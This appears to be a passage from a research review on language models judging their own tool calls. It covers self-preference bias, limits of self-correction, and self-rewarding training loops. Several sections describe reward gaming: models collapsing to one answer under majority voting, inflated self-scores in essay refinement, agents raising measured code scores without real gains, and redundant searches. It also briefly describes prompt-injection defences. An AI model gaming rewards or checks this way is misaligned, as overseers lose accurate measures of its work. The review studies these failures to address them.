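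Direct evidence on tool calls is scarce. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with a program that scored planned sequences of tool calls on the choice of tools, the structure of the arguments, the order of the calls and whether they covered the whole request. GPT-5.4 was the only model that both wrote and judged calls. It showed unusual self-bias only on the order of the calls, where its bias on a scale from 0 to 1 was +0.172 for its own calls and at most +0.008 for other models' calls.

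That pattern fits the idea that a model has its own way of arranging a task. But Verma and colleagues noticed it after the fact, in one model, and describe it as a correlation they can't independently re-verify. GPT-5.4 also judged its own calls about as accurately as the other judges did. On the hardest requests, without a reference answer, it agreed with the program 79.8% of the time, compared with 78.4% to 81.2% for the other five judges.

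Conversations with customers leave more room for style. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge how service agents handled complaints, and adjusted for how each judge used the scale. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B favoured their own families most, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5 did so much less, but it had by far the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, so a judge that seems fair on one task may not be fair on another.

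Khullar and colleagues tested a setup closer to an agent that grades itself as it works. They showed a model the same action either in a new conversation or as the model's own earlier turn in the current one. Across code and computer-use tasks, models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct in the second case. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action.

Since the action stays the same, this difference can't come from its quality or style. It affects training methods that put the verdict inside the trajectory, such as Wang and colleagues' method, which rewards self-assessments. The leniency may not cancel out in these methods, because Khullar and colleagues found that it was greater for incorrect code than for correct code, which narrows the gap between the ratings of good and bad attempts.

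### Which remedies reduce the bias?

The easiest remedy is to avoid telling the judge who wrote the output. The sample prompt for call B does this by attributing the call to "an assistant". Developers should also start a new conversation for the judgement, because deleting the words "your own" doesn't hide authorship when the transcript plainly shows that the model took the action. Hiding authorship can't remove a preference for familiar text, and Pombal and colleagues found self-preference without authorship labels.

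The form of the verdict also affects self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found much more of it when judges compared two outputs directly than when they applied a rubric or gave a score. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. More reasoning didn't reduce the bias on IFEval. At high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63.

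Rewriting both answers in the same style makes them harder to tell apart. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do this, Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The rewriting may have caused some of that drop by making the answers more equal in quality. Ordinary software can rewrite tool calls by putting the arguments in a fixed order and the dates in one format. Two calls that become identical can then share a score. A model would still have to rewrite free-text reasoning, and it might also correct or hide a mistake.

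In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers, to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it judged its own news summaries against those of GPT-3.5. Three outside models determined which of its choices were justified. The table gives the share of choices that each method reversed. The two steering methods differ in how the researchers calculated the vector, and both rows use vectors built with authorship hidden.

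| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimized vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A prompt that warned the judge about self-preference reversed none of the unjustified choices. Steering with the averaged vector reversed 97% of them, but it also reversed most of the justified ones. If a judge picked its own summary 100 times and 30 of those choices were unjustified, the averaged vector would correct 29 of them and spoil 61 of the 70 justified choices, while DPO would correct 15 and spoil 8. The averaged vector seems mostly to make the model choose the other summary, whichever is better.

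Adding judges from other families helps more reliably. When five models voted on the LiveCodeBench criteria, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20.15 to 4.18. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so much of the remaining ratio presumably reflects failures that the other judges also missed. On IFEval, none of the reductions was significant on its own. Voting also didn't improve overall accuracy in judging tool calls. On the hardest requests in Verma and colleagues' tests, a panel of six judges working without a reference answer scored 79.5%, while the best single judge scored 79.8%. Asking the policy for five verdicts would not have the same benefit as asking five different models, because every vote would reflect the same preference.

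A reference answer gives the judge something to check against besides its own preferences, but it doesn't fully remove the bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that can also process images, adding a reference changed the bias significantly in most cases, but every judge favoured its own outputs with or without one.

References can also make a judge less accurate. In Verma and colleagues' tests, showing the correct sequence of calls improved QwQ-32B's agreement with the program but reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9 points, mainly because Gemini marked down sequences that would have worked but ordered the calls differently. The researchers then gave Gemini a reference from an unrelated task. On hard requests, it matched the program 78.9% of the time with either reference and 84.6% of the time with none. A program can compare exact arguments, such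 as a date or a number of passengers, without favouring the policy's style.

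## Which errors does the model miss in its own tool calls?

A model that doesn't favor its own work can still approve a bad tool call because it misses the mistake. Self-evaluation relies on the model detecting errors it failed to avoid, and how often it can depends on the kind of error.

### When is judging easier than acting?

A judge can have several advantages over the policy, even with the same weights. It can compare finished calls, so a judge given both A and B can detect that "3/4" has two readings, even if the policy wrote B without considering another date. It may also have the tool's result, which didn't exist when the policy acted, and it can use more computation, for example by checking each argument in turn. These advantages don't help much if the right verdict depends on information the model lacks.

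Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage of judging over acting by how much a model's outputs improve after a judge filters them. They call this the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the model that judges them, and $J$ is average quality. The term $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is $f$'s answers after filtering or reweighting by $g$'s scores. For a self-judge, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. A filter that raises the share of correct calls from 30% to 53% has a gap of 23 percentage points. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most 1 point, so the researchers also divide the gap by the room for improvement, which gives 23/70, or about a third, for the same filter.

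In one study, models answered each question in two mathematics tests 128 times and judged each answer once. The study measured the gap between the accuracy of the answers selected using these judgments and the accuracy of all the answers. For the smallest models, with half a billion parameters, and for Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every form of judging, even though these models solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer, so a better agent's mistakes are harder to catch.

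Song and colleagues found that most models couldn't improve themselves on factual questions, or on reasoning problems beyond their abilities. Many tool arguments depend on facts, such as which airport a code refers to or how a particular user writes dates. The experiments used models without assistant training, so they are only a rough guide to agents.

A simple calculation shows why a self-judge can catch slips but not habits. Suppose the policy reads "3/4" correctly with probability $p$, and a copy acting as judge reads the request afresh with the same probability. The judge then accepts correct calls at rate $p$ and wrong ones at rate $1-p$, and the odds formula for filtering becomes

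$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

If the policy reads the date correctly 80% of the time, filtering raises the correct share to 94%, but if it does so only 20% of the time, filtering lowers the share to 6%. In this simplified case, the judge increases the share of whichever reading is already more common.

### Can a model correct itself?

If a model can correct its answer, why didn't it give the right one at first? Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, put this question to the optimistic studies of the time. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. These are the accuracies before and after two rounds of review:

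| Model and test | First answer | After reviewing itself | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process once an answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Earlier studies reported gains from self-correction that depended on using the answer key this way.

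The losses varied with the model and the prompt. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop in mathematics amounts to 13 questions. GPT-4-Turbo lost at most half a point over two rounds when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. Extra computation helped more when it was used for voting. With nine GPT-3.5 answers per question on the school mathematics test, a majority vote reached 88.2% and a debate between copies of the model reached 83.0%.

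Huang and colleagues found that review also appeared to help in a writing task where the review prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When they put the full description in the original prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and the review lowered the score to 75.1. Similarly, with tool calls, if only the judge's prompt mentions that the user is in London, the judge may catch the error in call B because it has more information rather than because judging is easier.

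Later results with tool calls are more encouraging. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write a call, receive a critique and revise the call. When the critic was an ordinary reasoning model of the same size and family, accuracy on ACEBench was 9.4 percentage points higher than without a critic. Training that critic to judge tool calls produced ToolRM, which added another 2 points. But the critic was a separate model from the policy and reasoned at length before commenting, so these results don't show a model correcting itself unaided.

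ToolACE-R's gains from repeated revision were uneven and came after training on reference calls. Feng and colleagues cite Stechly and colleagues (2025), who showed that simply prompting a model again can account for gains that researchers attribute to criticism. So the 2023 result is no longer a good general rule, but an improvement after review doesn't prove that the model found its mistake.

### Seven kinds of error

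How much a judge can notice depends on the evidence an error leaves in the record. The third column below is inferred from the reasoning above, not measured.

| Error | Example | Can a self-judge see it? | What else could catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | C, if the tool requires a passenger number | Usually | A schema check |
| Wrong tool | D | Usually, if the tool descriptions are clear | A reference call |
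| Plausible but wrong argument | Three passengers instead of two | Often, by rereading the request | A reference call |
| Misread request | B | Rarely, if it reads the request the same way | The user, or a recorded answer |
| Missing call | Booking without checking the baggage rules the user asked about | Only if it realises that the call was needed | A list of required steps |
| Invented result | Quoting a fare that no tool returned | Usually, if it has the tool's output | A program that compares the two |
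| Unnoticed side effect | A search that also places a paid hold on the seats | Not unless the tool's reply mentions it | A comparison of the account before and after |

The same call can belong in different rows, depending on what caused the error. If the policy wrote the date 4 March by accident, the error is a wrong argument, and a copy of the policy will probably detect it. If the policy and its copy both read the date in the request as month first, the error is a misread request, and the copy will probably miss it.

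The tool returns a list of real flights on 4 March, which doesn't reveal this shared error. Suppose the agent then books two seats and reports, "Your flights to Madrid on 4 March are confirmed." A judge reading the whole trajectory will find that the call, result, booking and final message all agree, so only evidence about what the user meant can reveal the mistake.

Missing calls are difficult for a different reason. When an agent should have asked the user about the date but didn't, the judge has no faulty question to inspect. If the judge interprets the request the same way the agent did, it won't detect that a question was needed.

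### How accurately do models judge tool calls?

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,983 pairs, each with a correct response and a wrong one produced by one of seven capable models. The wrong responses cover 20 types of error. A prompted judge compares the two responses in each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the correct one both times.

| Judge | All pairs | Multi-turn tasks |
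|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 59.4% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| ToolRM, the same model after training | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 71.2% | 61.2% |

Claude 4 Sonnet was the best of the general models. ToolRM, with only 4 billion parameters, beat it after training on 29,500 pairs of responses that a program labelled using reference calls. The researchers first trained a judge to score single responses, but it learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls. Comparing two responses avoided this problem, which supports the idea that judging is easier with complete responses to choose between.

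The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. InternLM2-7B-Reward scores each response separately, so the order can't affect it, and guessing would earn 50%. A prompted judge that guessed independently each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. ToolRM's lead of less than a point over InternLM2-7B-Reward therefore probably understates how much better it distinguishes the responses, though ToolRM is well behind on multi-turn tasks.

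These scores also combine two kinds of failure. Claude sometimes contradicts itself when the order of the two responses is swapped, and sometimes prefers the wrong response in both orders. Developers can discard only the pairs on which it contradicts itself. If Claude judged each pair once, in random order, its accuracy could be anywhere from 64%, if it was wrong in both orders on every failed pair, to 82%, if it contradicted itself on all of them.

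The general models here date from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges reached about 80% on the hardest requests in AgentJudgeBench, but that test used a different format, so the higher figures alone aren't evidence of progress.

Li and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves when a judge selects from many attempts. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 823 ACEBench tasks. Compared with taking a single response, selection by the untrained judge raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points (about 16 tasks), and selection by ToolRM raised it by 3.2 points (about 26 tasks). These small gains are generation-verification gaps with a related judge.

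### Do different models miss the same errors?

The ToolRM scores don't show how well a model catches its own mistakes. Some judges in the benchmark also supplied wrong responses, but the scores don't separate a judge's own errors from other models'. The closest measurement is in AgentJudgeBench, where GPT-5.4 judged its own calls about as accurately as five other judges did. That could mean GPT-5.4 detects its own errors well, or that the other judges miss the same ones.

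The panel result from that benchmark suggests that judges share many mistakes. If six judges were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no verdicts and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time, with ties split evenly. The actual panel scored 79.5%, slightly below its best member, so the judges must have failed on many of the same requests. Some of these failures could be mistakes in the program's labels, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong label. This evidence is also indirect, because it concerns errors in judging and doesn't show that the models would make the same errors when acting.

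Even a single model can give somewhat more varied judgments if it uses several forms of judging. Song and colleagues found that the accepted answers differed noticeably between forms, and that combining forms could improve the result. A second form may catch an error that the first missed, but a model that always puts the month first in dates will probably do so in every form.

### What can outside checks catch?

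Running a call reveals some errors that a schema check misses, such as an airport that doesn't exist, but call B passes the schema check and runs without an error. Comparing the environment before and after an attempt can reveal an unwanted charge or a missing booking, but someone has to specify which changes are acceptable. A program that doesn't have the user's intended date would record B's booking as a success.

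Rules can catch actions that seem justified to the model. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) checks every tool call with a "gate", a program compiled from a written security policy. One rule blocks payments unless the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's records. The gate records whether each piece of text came from the user or a tool, so an attacker's instruction hidden in a document can't count as the user's permission, even if it convinces the agent.

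Yu tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, with Qwen3-8B as the policy. Yu first trained the model on its own successful attempts that broke no rules. Yu then used DPO to train it on pairs of those attempts and rejected ones, and compared different ways of choosing the rejected ones. The full method cut off each rejected attempt just after the first turn with a forbidden call.

| Training | Attempts that broke a rule | Successful attacks |
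|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on all successes | 30.8% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuning on rule-abiding successes | 28.8% | 5.5% |
| Then DPO against failures that broke no rule | 31.9% | 6.5% |
| Then DPO against attempts in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% |
| Then DPO against attempts that broke a rule | 10.3% | 0.5% |

The gate added little as a filter but a great deal as a source of bad examples. It also supplied information that the outcome didn't, since 71 of 570 successful training attempts contained a call that the gate would block. But in 26 of those 71, the blocked call was a legitimate action that the task required, so the gate was wrong by the user's standards. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's attempts through the gate before training to find rules that block legitimate actions.

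Part of the improvement came from avoiding tools altogether. In the banking tasks, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. No rule-abiding attempt in the training pool included a payment, so the agent had no accepted example of when to pay. Success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something fell from 64.3% to zero, though this figure covers only two tasks. On an airline benchmark with a different set of rules, an agent trained with DPO made no changes to bookings in 60 simulated conversations. The same gate supplied the training signal and measured the rate of rule-breaking, so that rate can't be used to find mistakes in the rules.

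A rule for flight searches could require every date to come from the user's message. It would block a date the agent invented, but it could miss a date the agent misread, because "3/4" can mean March 4 or April 3.

### References that the model writes itself

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the reference calls for its own training. It trains two copies of the same base model separately. The "generator" writes a user request, a list of tools and a reference call, and the "solver" learns to match the reference. A program checks that the chosen tool is on the list, that the required arguments are present and that the argument values appear in the request.

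The solver attempts each task eight times, and the generator receives the highest reward for tasks that the solver gets right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The current solver also rates whether each reference call makes sense for the request. The researchers then train the solver only on tasks where its answers agree consistently enough with the reference.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score on five tool-use tests rose from 24.9% to 47.8%, slightly above the 46.1% it reached with the best of four existing datasets. The 3-billion-parameter version gained only 4.5 points. Still, a model can evidently learn a lot from its own imperfect references, at least if it starts out weak.

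The remaining errors fit the idea that form is easier to check than meaning. Structural errors, such as the wrong tool or the wrong number of calls, fell by nearly half. Wrong values and missing arguments also became less common but remained the main obstacle. Correct values and complete arguments may be harder to learn, though, so this pattern doesn't prove that shared errors are the cause.

On the Madrid request, these checks could favor the wrong date. Suppose the generator writes a reference call with the correct date, 3 April, and the solver always chooses 4 March. The generator gets no difficulty reward, because Acikgoz and colleagues assume that a task the solver never solves is probably flawed. If the generator also writes 4 March, its agreement with the solver makes the wrong reference look reliable.

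The rule that values must appear in the request creates another problem. A reference containing "2026-04-03" loses part of its reward if the request contains only "3/4". The generator could avoid the penalty by adding "2026-04-03" to the request, but the solver would then get no practice with ambiguous dates. The researchers acknowledge that some poor tasks pass every check, especially with smaller models. They haven't yet reported how much results vary between training runs.

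### Testing the judge first

Developers can also test a judge on examples with known labels before using its verdicts. Feng and colleagues do this for the checks their system writes for office tasks. The system creates control cases that should pass, error cases that should fail and boundary cases that are nearly right. For the flight request, A could be a control case, B a boundary case and C an error case. Separate model judges label the cases without seeing the checks.

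When a check disagrees with a label, the system tries to repair the check. A repair must fix at least one disagreement, preserve every earlier agreement and leave no case undecided. After these tests, the checks reversed the order of fewer than a fifth of the output pairs that the benchmark graders had ranked. This measure favors the checks because ties don't count as reversals, and some of the outputs may have helped shape the checks.

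The labels come from language models, and Feng and colleagues didn't measure how accurate they are. If the labelling judges read "3/4" as 4 March, they will mark call B as correct. Once a check agrees with that label, the system will reject any later repair that makes the check fail B, because the check would no longer match the label. Verified outcomes, which SERA uses to train its rubrics, would be more reliable labels where a program can supply them.

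Feng and colleagues suggest using the finished checks as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they don't evaluate that part of their system. Their results therefore don't show whether the checks would remain reliable while a policy was trained against them.

### When a right answer hides a needless call

A judge can catch errors that outside checks on the final answer miss. For example, a reward for the right booking does not penalize the pointless hotel search D. *Spurious Tool Use* shows how a model can develop a habit of needless calls. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They gave it a web search and a Python interpreter, and rewarded only correct answers. They also attached an irrelevant label resembling a web-index entry to every factual question.

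The agent came to associate the label with searching. When the researchers attached it to school mathematics problems, the agent's search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it), so a reward based on answers would be nearly the same in both cases.

They then added a judge, GPT-5 Nano, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call it flagged as unnecessary. The search rate on the same problems fell to 0.2%, with or without the label. They instructed the judge to decide whether a competent model could answer the question without the tool, and not to consider whether the tool input "looks reasonable by itself". A search query can be sensible in itself but unnecessary for solving an arithmetic problem.

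GPT-5 Nano is an outside judge, so the experiment doesn't test self-evaluation. A judge with the policy's current weights might have learned the same association and approved the searches. The experiment also didn't test a frozen copy from before training, which might do better because the untrained model almost never searched on these problems.

The reported results for the judge's reward cover only mathematics, where searching was never necessary, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it. The penalty is large enough that an agent earns less for a correct answer after three calls the judge considers needless (−0.5) than for a wrong answer with no calls (0). If the judge often mistook useful searches for needless ones, the agent would learn to guess.

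## What happens when the loop is repeated for many rounds?

If each round trains the agent on the calls the judge accepted in the previous round, the agent can become more accurate overall while the errors it shares with the judge become more common.

### Three kinds of call

Suppose 30% of the policy's calls are correct, 10% contain a shared error, such as the misread date in call B, and 60% contain a visible error, which the judge can often detect, such as a missing passenger number. The judge accepts 80% of the correct calls, the same share of calls with shared errors, and 30% of calls with visible errors. In the next round, the policy makes the three kinds of call in the same proportions as they appear among the accepted calls.

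From 1,000 calls, the judge accepts 240 correct ones, 80 shared errors and 180 visible errors. Dividing by the total of 500 gives the next round's shares. If kind $i$ starts with share $s_i$ and the judge accepts it at rate $a_i$, its share after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{s_i\, a_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j s_j\, a_j^{\,n}}$$

which is the one-round filter formula applied again and again.

| After | Correct | Shared errors | Visible errors | Calls the judge would accept |
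|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| One round | 48% | 16% | 36% | 62% |
| Two rounds | 62% | 21% | 17% | 71% |
| Three rounds | 70% | 23% | 7% | 76% |
| Many rounds | 75% | 25% | 0% | 80% |

Accuracy and the proportion of shared errors both rise to two and a half times their starting values. The ratio of correct calls to shared errors stays at three to one because the judge accepts both at the same rate. If the judge caught more of the visible errors, the loop would reach the same end point in fewer rounds.

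The outcome is worse if the judge slightly prefers the shared error. If it accepts that error 85% of the time instead of 80%, accuracy peaks at 68% after four rounds, then falls to 62% by the tenth and 47% by the twentieth. The effect of an outside check also compounds. If the check catches a tenth of the shared errors that the original judge would accept, only about 10% of calls contain a shared error after ten rounds, and eventually almost none do.

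The calculation assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed, the policy copies the accepted mix perfectly, no new kinds of error appear, and every request produces the same mix of calls. None of these assumptions holds in real training. For example, an update may move the policy only part of the way to the accepted mix or overshoot it, and a judge that shares the policy's weights changes along with the policy.

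The last assumption matters most for dates. Suppose the shared errors all come from one in ten requests, and the policy always gets those requests wrong. If training keeps the same number of examples for each request, the shared errors stay at 10% unless the policy starts making the same error on other requests. But an outside check can't raise the share of correct calls on those requests, because the policy never produces a correct call to select.

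### Self-Rewarding Language Models, round by round

The chat experiment by Yuan and colleagues is an early record of such a loop. M1, M2 and M3 are its three successive models, each of which judged the training pairs for the next. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo to produce the win rates:

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
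| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

A fourth round reached 22.97%. The gains were 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and the researchers expected them to run out.

Two rounds of self-training improved the model's judging only slightly, adding 3 points to its agreement with human rankings. Training on human-ranked examples had already raised that agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. On another measure, how often people ranked the model's full-mark answers as the best, M3 did slightly worse than M2 (43.2% compared with 44.3%).

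The growth in length makes the win rates harder to interpret, since model judges tend to favour long answers. Human judges also preferred the later models in a blind test, but the judges were the researchers themselves and the test covered only 50 instructions. Scores on some standard tests fell between M1 and M3, including from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics. The loop also had outside help during training, when Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts so that the researchers could decide when to stop.

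*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a rule against long answers. The preferred answer was the shortest of those with nearly the top score, and the rejected answer was the longest of those with nearly the lowest score. Average length then stayed close to 2,000 characters. The length-adjusted win rate still rose from 25.5% to 34.9% in three rounds, so longer answers can't explain all the gains from self-rewarding. The fourth round added only 0.6 points.

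The full method also had the model compare its own judgements and trained it to prefer the better ones. This version reached 39.4% after four rounds. The model was trained as a judge only in the first two rounds, but its lead over ordinary self-rewarding was largest in the fourth, at 4 points.

Other loops got worse in later rounds. In a comparison from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a model judge's verdicts supplied the training pairs. With one starting model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9% in the third round. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts every round contributed to the drop.

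### Saturation, loss of variety and reward gaming

A loop can stop working in three different ways, and the judge's scores alone may not reveal which one has happened.

| Failure | Judge's scores | Verified accuracy | Madrid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Nearly equal across attempts | Levels off | The agent makes calls A and B, and the judge can't rank them |
| Loss of variety | Often high and nearly equal | Levels off or falls | The agent makes call B in every attempt |
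| Reward gaming | Rise | Stalls or falls | The agent writes "date confirmed" without checking |

The last row of the three-class calculation shows saturation. The judge accepts both remaining kinds of call at the same rate, so further filtering does not change their proportions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, traced saturation in DPO to the training pairs. (This is not the Wang whose agents assess their own progress.) As the policy improved, its worst answers improved too, until the rejected answers resembled the preferred ones. Over four rounds, the gap between their scores, as measured by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its initial size. The DPO update for a pair is proportional to

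$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

and the researchers prove, under a smoothness assumption, that this difference shrinks to zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

Their remedy is to take the rejected answer from the original model whenever its worst answer scores lower than the current model's. They also train a temporary "future" model, which can supply better preferred answers. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.4% this way, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same computation. For an agent, though, old mistakes may make easy but uninformative pairs. If the original policy often omitted the passenger number and the current one never does, pairing B with C gives a large score gap but teaches nothing about dates. Rewarding the judge simply for spreading its scores apart doesn't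 help either, as SERA's failed attempt showed.

Loss of variety is harder to reverse than saturation. A better judge can restart training that has saturated, but it can't select a call that the policy has stopped making. Majority voting, for example, rewards an attempt if it gives the policy's most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. A policy that starts out making call B in 60% of attempts and call A in 40% moves towards always making B.

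The type of self-generated reward affects where the model's output loses variety. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that rewards for confidence concentrated probability on a small set of tokens throughout the text. With majority voting, the reasoning largely kept its structure while the final answer became consistently wrong. Scores on programming and general-knowledge tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the collapse.

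### When agreement replaces correctness

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training with majority voting succeeded at first but later collapsed. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The reward was based on agreement between solutions, and the model was not prompted to evaluate them.

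At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on unseen competition problems. With two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the self-reward jumped. The model had started writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Always giving the same answer earns a perfect reward because the model's answers then always agree with each other.

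A prompted judge would probably notice if an agent searched for flights to Madrid for a user going to Rome, so gaming the judge usually takes a subtler trick. But with majority voting, it is unusually easy to see how gaming works.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on 30 test problems without their answers. For nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer on each attempt, and the reward stopped providing a useful signal, but accuracy didn't collapse. So a policy can lose variety and saturate without gaming its reward. The researchers suspect that a steady supply of new problems makes the model more likely to adopt one answer for all of them, while with only 30 problems it can settle on a separate answer to each.

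Testing on a model that already specialises in mathematics may also make majority voting look more robust than it is. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several models for longer, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable with majority voting. That model still collapsed after about 200 steps when it was rewarded for its own confidence. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

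### Gaming a prompted judge

Reward gaming doesn't require changing the weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay and gave advice, and the author revised it. Three people independently scored each version using the same rubric.

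With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell after the last revision. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but human judges also scored its later revisions higher.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The history the author and judge shared seems to have mattered more. When they saw different numbers of earlier versions, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. This is another reason to start a new conversation for each verdict.

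Agents can also game measurements made by a program. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) reports on agents that repeatedly rewrote code to improve a measured score. In 73.8% of the attempts to speed up code for graphics processors, the score improved but performance on the real task did not.

### A tool-using agent that kept searching

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) shows how this can happen with tool calls. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about images using an image cropper, an image search and a text search. The judge was Qwen3-VL-Plus, a related model that stayed frozen, so this was not self-evaluation. A third model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, listed the facts the agent needed to find for each question.

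The judge answered two yes-or-no questions about each call. Did it aim at a needed fact, and did the agent's next reasoning step pick up that fact? For a question with $N$ needed facts, the process reward was

$$\frac{1}{N}\big(0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D\big)$$

Here $H_{\text{info}}$ is the number of facts the agent picked up, $H_{\text{goal}}$ is the number it aimed at, $M$ is the number of calls aimed at none of them, and $D$ is the number of repeated calls for the same fact. The training reward was 0.5 times this score plus separate rewards for the correct answer and valid formatting.

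In one run, the researchers rewarded only the aim of each call and removed the terms for picking up facts and for repetition. The process reward rose to about 1.6, but the answer reward collapsed after about 100 steps. The full formula can't exceed 1, so the simpler version probably paid for repeated calls. These are the results at the end of training:

| Process reward | Accuracy on search questions | Accuracy on visual questions | Calls per question |
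|---|---|---|---|
| Aim only | 34.6% | 83.4% | 5.36 |
| Full formula | 59.4% | 83.4% | 1.55 |
| None (answers only) | 58.0% | 85.1% | 3.11 |

In one published example, the aim-only agent searched for a game's release date. Its first search returned the date, but it made eight more searches before answering correctly. Under the full formula, with an assumed penalty of 0.1 per repeat, one successful search would score 1 and nine would score 0.2.

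The judge may have made no mistake here, since all the repeated searches did aim at the release date. The problem was what the reward counted, so a more accurate judge would have rewarded the same useless searches.

The full formula mainly made the agent more efficient. Its average accuracy across all the tests was 69.7%, compared with 69.6% for answer rewards alone, though the answer-only run used about half as many training examples. Each result comes from a single training run, so these figures don't show how often an aim-only reward would fail.

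### What does the theory guarantee?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the success of repeated self-rewarding. Their self-reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives to its own answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

An answer receives more reward the more likely the policy is to write it. The reward uses no judging prompt, rubric or tool result.

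Let $y_T^*$ be the answer that the policy considers most likely after $T$ rounds. The main theorem limits how often the policy gives this answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

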